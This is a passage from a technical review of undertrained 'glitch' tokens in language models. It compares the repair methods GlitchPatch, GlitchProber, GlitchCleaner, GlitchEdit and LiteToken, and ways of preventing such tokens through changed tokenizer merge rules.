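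This tolerance comes from instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to answer requests. Base models, which lack this training, recognise the split words but can't write fluently after them. The base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B both repeated over 90% of words given in unusual tokens, but neither did much better than chance at distinguishing correctly spelled words in such tokens from real misspellings. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions process the text as if it were misspelled. The base model imitates the apparent errors ("I aam glade tio hear"), while the chat model has learned to answer fluently however the question is written.

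Retokenizing is therefore a riskier repair for base models. Even in a chat model, it could replace the effects of an undertrained token with internal signs of a misspelling, and a researcher might mistake those signs for part of the text's meaning, though this second risk is conjecture.

Models also tolerate non-canonical tokenization less well outside English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, retokenized whole prompts in 27 languages. Scores fell by an average of 24% in Llama 3.1 8B, 11% in Qwen3 8B and 10% in Gemma 3 12B, and they fell more in languages whose words normally take more tokens. Fine-tuning on several tokenizations of the same text reduced these losses, and fine-tuning on English alone helped other languages too. Many undertrained tokens belong to the languages with larger losses. Chizhov, Bogomolov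 and Yamshchikov (2026), in *From Where Words Come*, classified the most suspicious 2% of tokens in Qwen2.5 Coder 3B and found that 93% contained non-Latin characters.

### GlitchPatch

An obvious way to retokenize is to delete the merge rule that creates a glitch token. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.8-27B, and both models had more glitch tokens afterward. The deletions repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens but broke 10% and 6% of the tokens that had worked. For example, without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer can't build "Infrastructure" and splits it into three pieces that the model handles badly.

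GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer alone and replaces token numbers after it has run. It prepares a table of replacements in four steps:

1. It finds the ways to write the glitch token's text using only tokens that pass tests of repetition, spelling and length.
2. It ranks these candidates by how often their pieces, and neighbouring pairs of pieces, fail on three extra prompts. It keeps the best eight.
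3. It discards any candidate that fails one of three check prompts, then scores the rest on 12 other prompts.
4. It tests the highest scorer on four more prompts. If the candidate fails any of them, the original token stays.

With the default settings, the score in the third step is

$$U=\frac{N_{\text{fix}}}{12}-2\,\frac{N_{\text{reg}}}{m_+}-0.02\,\frac{\Delta}{8}$$

where $m_+$ is the number of prompts that the original token passes, $N_{\text{fix}}$ the number of failures that the candidate repairs, $N_{\text{reg}}$ the number of passes that it breaks, and $\Delta$ the number of tokens it adds. Suppose the original passes four of the 12 prompts, and a candidate with three pieces repairs seven failures. If it breaks nothing, it scores 0.58. If it breaks one of the four passes, it scores only 0.08, barely above the required 0.05.

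Across ten models, Tang and colleagues repaired an average of 85% of glitch tokens, from 80.5% in Gemma 4 E4B to 91% in Llama 3.1 70B. Always splitting a glitch token at its last merge repaired only 38% to 44% in the three models tested, so the search accounts for much of the success. In Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of glitch tokens had no possible replacement, mostly because they were already very short. No working token stopped working, which the design guarantees because the table lists only glitch tokens.

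The tests behind the 85% figure label 12–20% of each vocabulary as glitch tokens, which is too many for the figure to be a repair rate for undertrained tokens alone. Splitting a word also makes its letters easier to identify, even if its original embedding was fine. Zheng and colleagues found that character-level tokens raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at counting letters from 66.5% to 73.5%. Some of the spelling and length repairs may therefore have nothing to do with undertraining. Easier spelling can't explain all the repairs, since GlitchPatch also repaired 82% of the tokens that failed the repetition test. A separate repair rate for tokens that fail Land and Bartolo's stricter test would be more informative.

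The best evidence that the repair improves the model's internal state is that the model predicts the text after a glitch token better. Tang and colleagues placed 1,000 glitch tokens per model in natural passages and measured the loss on the next 32 tokens with and without the repair. Those 32 tokens were the same in both conditions, and the repair reduced the loss on them by 3.8% on average.

The repairs had small side effects. Accuracy on questions about the words around a repaired token changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. In general benchmarks, 489 questions triggered a replacement. Five of their answers changed from wrong to right, and two from right to wrong.

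The table is valid for only one set of weights, and rebuilding it takes 0.4 to 2.1 hours on eight A100 GPUs. If a model has separate tables before and after fine-tuning, the two versions may receive different tokens for the same prompt, so comparing them fairly requires one shared table.

### Repairs inside the model

GlitchProber, the detector from Zhang and colleagues, can also repair tokens by adjusting activations. In the later feed-forward blocks, it identifies neurons that are active for over 99% of normal tokens and neurons that are never active for them. When the model processes a glitch token, GlitchProber raises the activations of the first group and scales down those of the second. This repaired 50% of glitch tokens on average across five models from 2023 and 2024, compared with 37% when the size of the adjustment was fixed in advance.

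The adjustment lowered Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 31.5% to 30.1% on school maths problems and from 45.3% to 41.7% on a broad knowledge test. Fine-tuning the whole model on 3,000 examples of repetition lowered these scores much more, to 23.8% and 22.9%.

Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference, train a small adapter instead. For two of the weight matrices in each later feed-forward block, the repaired model uses

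$$W'=W+\lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}AB$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow trainable matrices, $r=4$ is their rank and $\alpha=4$ is a scaling factor. The switch $\lambda$ is 1 if the prompt contains a listed glitch token and 0 otherwise. The adapter adds less than 0.1% to the model's parameters.

GlitchCleaner repaired 87% of glitch tokens on average in the same five models. Fan and colleagues compare this with GlitchProber's 50%, but they took that rate from the earlier paper, which used different lists of glitch tokens. They also trained the adapter on the listed tokens, using the prompt that had identified them, and describe no separate tokens or prompts for the main test, so the 87% may partly reflect memorised answers.

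Tang and colleagues tested both methods on their ten newer models, along with GlitchEdit, which mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbours. They also gave five of the models realistic tasks, such as answering questions about a named entity, copying a sentence and completing code. Without repair, average accuracy on these tasks was 45.2%.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens repaired | Accuracy on realistic tasks | Added response time |
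|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | Tokens in the prompt | 85.1% | 67.8% | Under 0.1% |
| GlitchCleaner | Later feed-forward weights, when switched on | 70.7% | 57.9% | About 1% |
| GlitchEdit | The token's embedding | 58.4% | 51.9% | None |
| GlitchProber | Later feed-forward activations | 24.6% | 46.8% | About 9% |

GlitchCleaner's gain on the realistic tasks suggests that its adapter learned more than a list of answers. The ranking of the methods is somewhat uncertain because each group found its own to be the best. Results also depend on how researchers rebuild a rival method. Fan and colleagues' simple version of GlitchProber cut Llama 2's speed from 66 to 12 tokens per second, a far larger slowdown than 9%.

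### Removing leftover fragments

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, remove the fragments that merging leaves behind, such as " includ". For each token, they count its appearances in the final tokenized text ($F_1$) and the appearances of longer tokens built from it ($F_2$). A low value of

$$R=\frac{F_1}{F_1+F_2}$$

means that the token nearly always disappears into something longer. They keep useful prefixes such as "re" by also requiring the removed tokens to have predictable neighbours. By this definition, leftover fragments make up between 4% (BLOOM) and 10% (Gemma 3) of the English tokens in six tokenizers.

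LiteToken splits each fragment into its earlier parts and then lets the remaining merges recombine them. For instance, " democr" and "atically" become " democratic" and "ally". It also deletes the fragments' output embeddings, so the model can't generate those fragments. Without retraining, scores on six benchmarks fell by about one percentage point or less. None of the scores rose, so the method appears to reduce performance slightly. On questions with deliberate typing errors that produced these fragments, LiteToken reduced the drop in Qwen3 8B's score from 1.8 to 0.8 points.

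LiteToken would detect " TheNitrome" only if the reference text contained " TheNitromeFan". It isn't designed to detect complete but useless tokens such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", which the tokenizer doesn't merge into longer ones.

### Which artefacts a repair removes

A repaired token can still have a defective output embedding. Suppose GlitchPatch replaces " xqz" with " x" and "qz". The model can now repeat the string by writing the same two pieces, so it passes the repetition test without using the output embedding of " xqz". That embedding is unchanged, so " xqz" can still appear in a logit-lens list.

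| Change | Effect when the token is in a prompt | Effect on vocabulary readouts |
|---|---|---|
| GlitchPatch | The model reads other tokens | The old output embedding remains |
| GlitchProber or GlitchCleaner | Later layers change, but the input embedding and early layers don't | The old output embedding remains |
| GlitchEdit, untied model | The model reads a new input embedding | The old output embedding remains |
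| GlitchEdit, tied model | The model reads a new input embedding | The output embedding changes too |
| LiteToken | The model reads other tokens | The output embedding is gone |

In a tied model, GlitchEdit could create a new artefact. For example, if it mixes a token's row equally with the average of its neighbours' rows, and the two give logits of −8 and 6, the new logit is −1. The token then rises in readouts wherever its neighbours do, and its apparent meaning comes from them.

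Retokenizing should help most with attribution and with steering vectors built from prompts, because it keeps the undertrained input embedding out of the calculation. It also gives attribution a natural comparison, since the original and repaired prompts contain the same text. But the repaired prompt has more tokens, so later positions no longer line up with the original, and the researcher has to sum the attribution scores of the tokens that replace the undertrained one. An automated prompt search can bypass the repair if it chooses token IDs directly.

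Retraining the defective rows would address the errors in readouts, but it would also change the model being studied. The new output embeddings compete with all the others for probability, so a readout that uses them describes the retrained model. A researcher studying the original model can instead use an exclusion set, which removes the same tokens from the list without training new vectors for them.

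### Preventing undertrained tokens

Prevention can start with the merge rule, which normally considers only a pair's frequency. Chizhov and colleagues changed this rule for tokenizers trained on code. Their most effective version picks the pair with the highest value of

$$F\cdot \log R\cdot L$$

where $F$ is the pair's frequency, $R$ the number of code repositories that contain it (no longer LiteToken's ratio), and $L$ the number of programming languages. A pair that occurs 10,000 times in a single repository scores zero, because log 1 is zero. A pair that occurs 500 times across 100 repositories and three languages scores about 6,900.

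They trained a 100-million-parameter model with each tokenizer and applied Land and Bartolo's repetition test to the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary, or 646 tokens. Of these, 640 failed with ordinary merging and 44 failed with the new rule. The new rule's tokenizer also compressed unseen code slightly better. The remaining failures were mostly unavoidable fragments such as "OOLEAN", from "BOOLEAN". The true reduction may be larger, because nearly every token tested under ordinary merging failed, and more failures probably lay among the untested tokens.

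This measures prevention directly, but only for code and very small models. For ordinary text, Chizhov and colleagues suggest using books or documents in place of repositories and omitting the language factor, but they did not test this.

The evidence that it helps to match the tokenizer's training text to the model's is less direct. It comes mainly from comparing GPT-NeoX with OLMo, which is not a controlled experiment because the models also differ in other ways.

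The controlled experiments on weight decay and Coupled Adam show that training settings change the vectors of rare and absent tokens, but neither setting can make a model learn how to use a token that never appeared in its training data.

Other measures are still only recommendations. Land and Bartolo advise developers to process text the same way when training the tokenizer, training the model and using it, to check for unreachable tokens, and to look for undertrained tokens after small test runs. The code experiment, which needed only two A100 processors per model, suggests that a small run can reveal a large problem. But a small run may not predict exactly which tokens will fail in the final model, since the counts for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B differ widely even though the models share a tokenizer.
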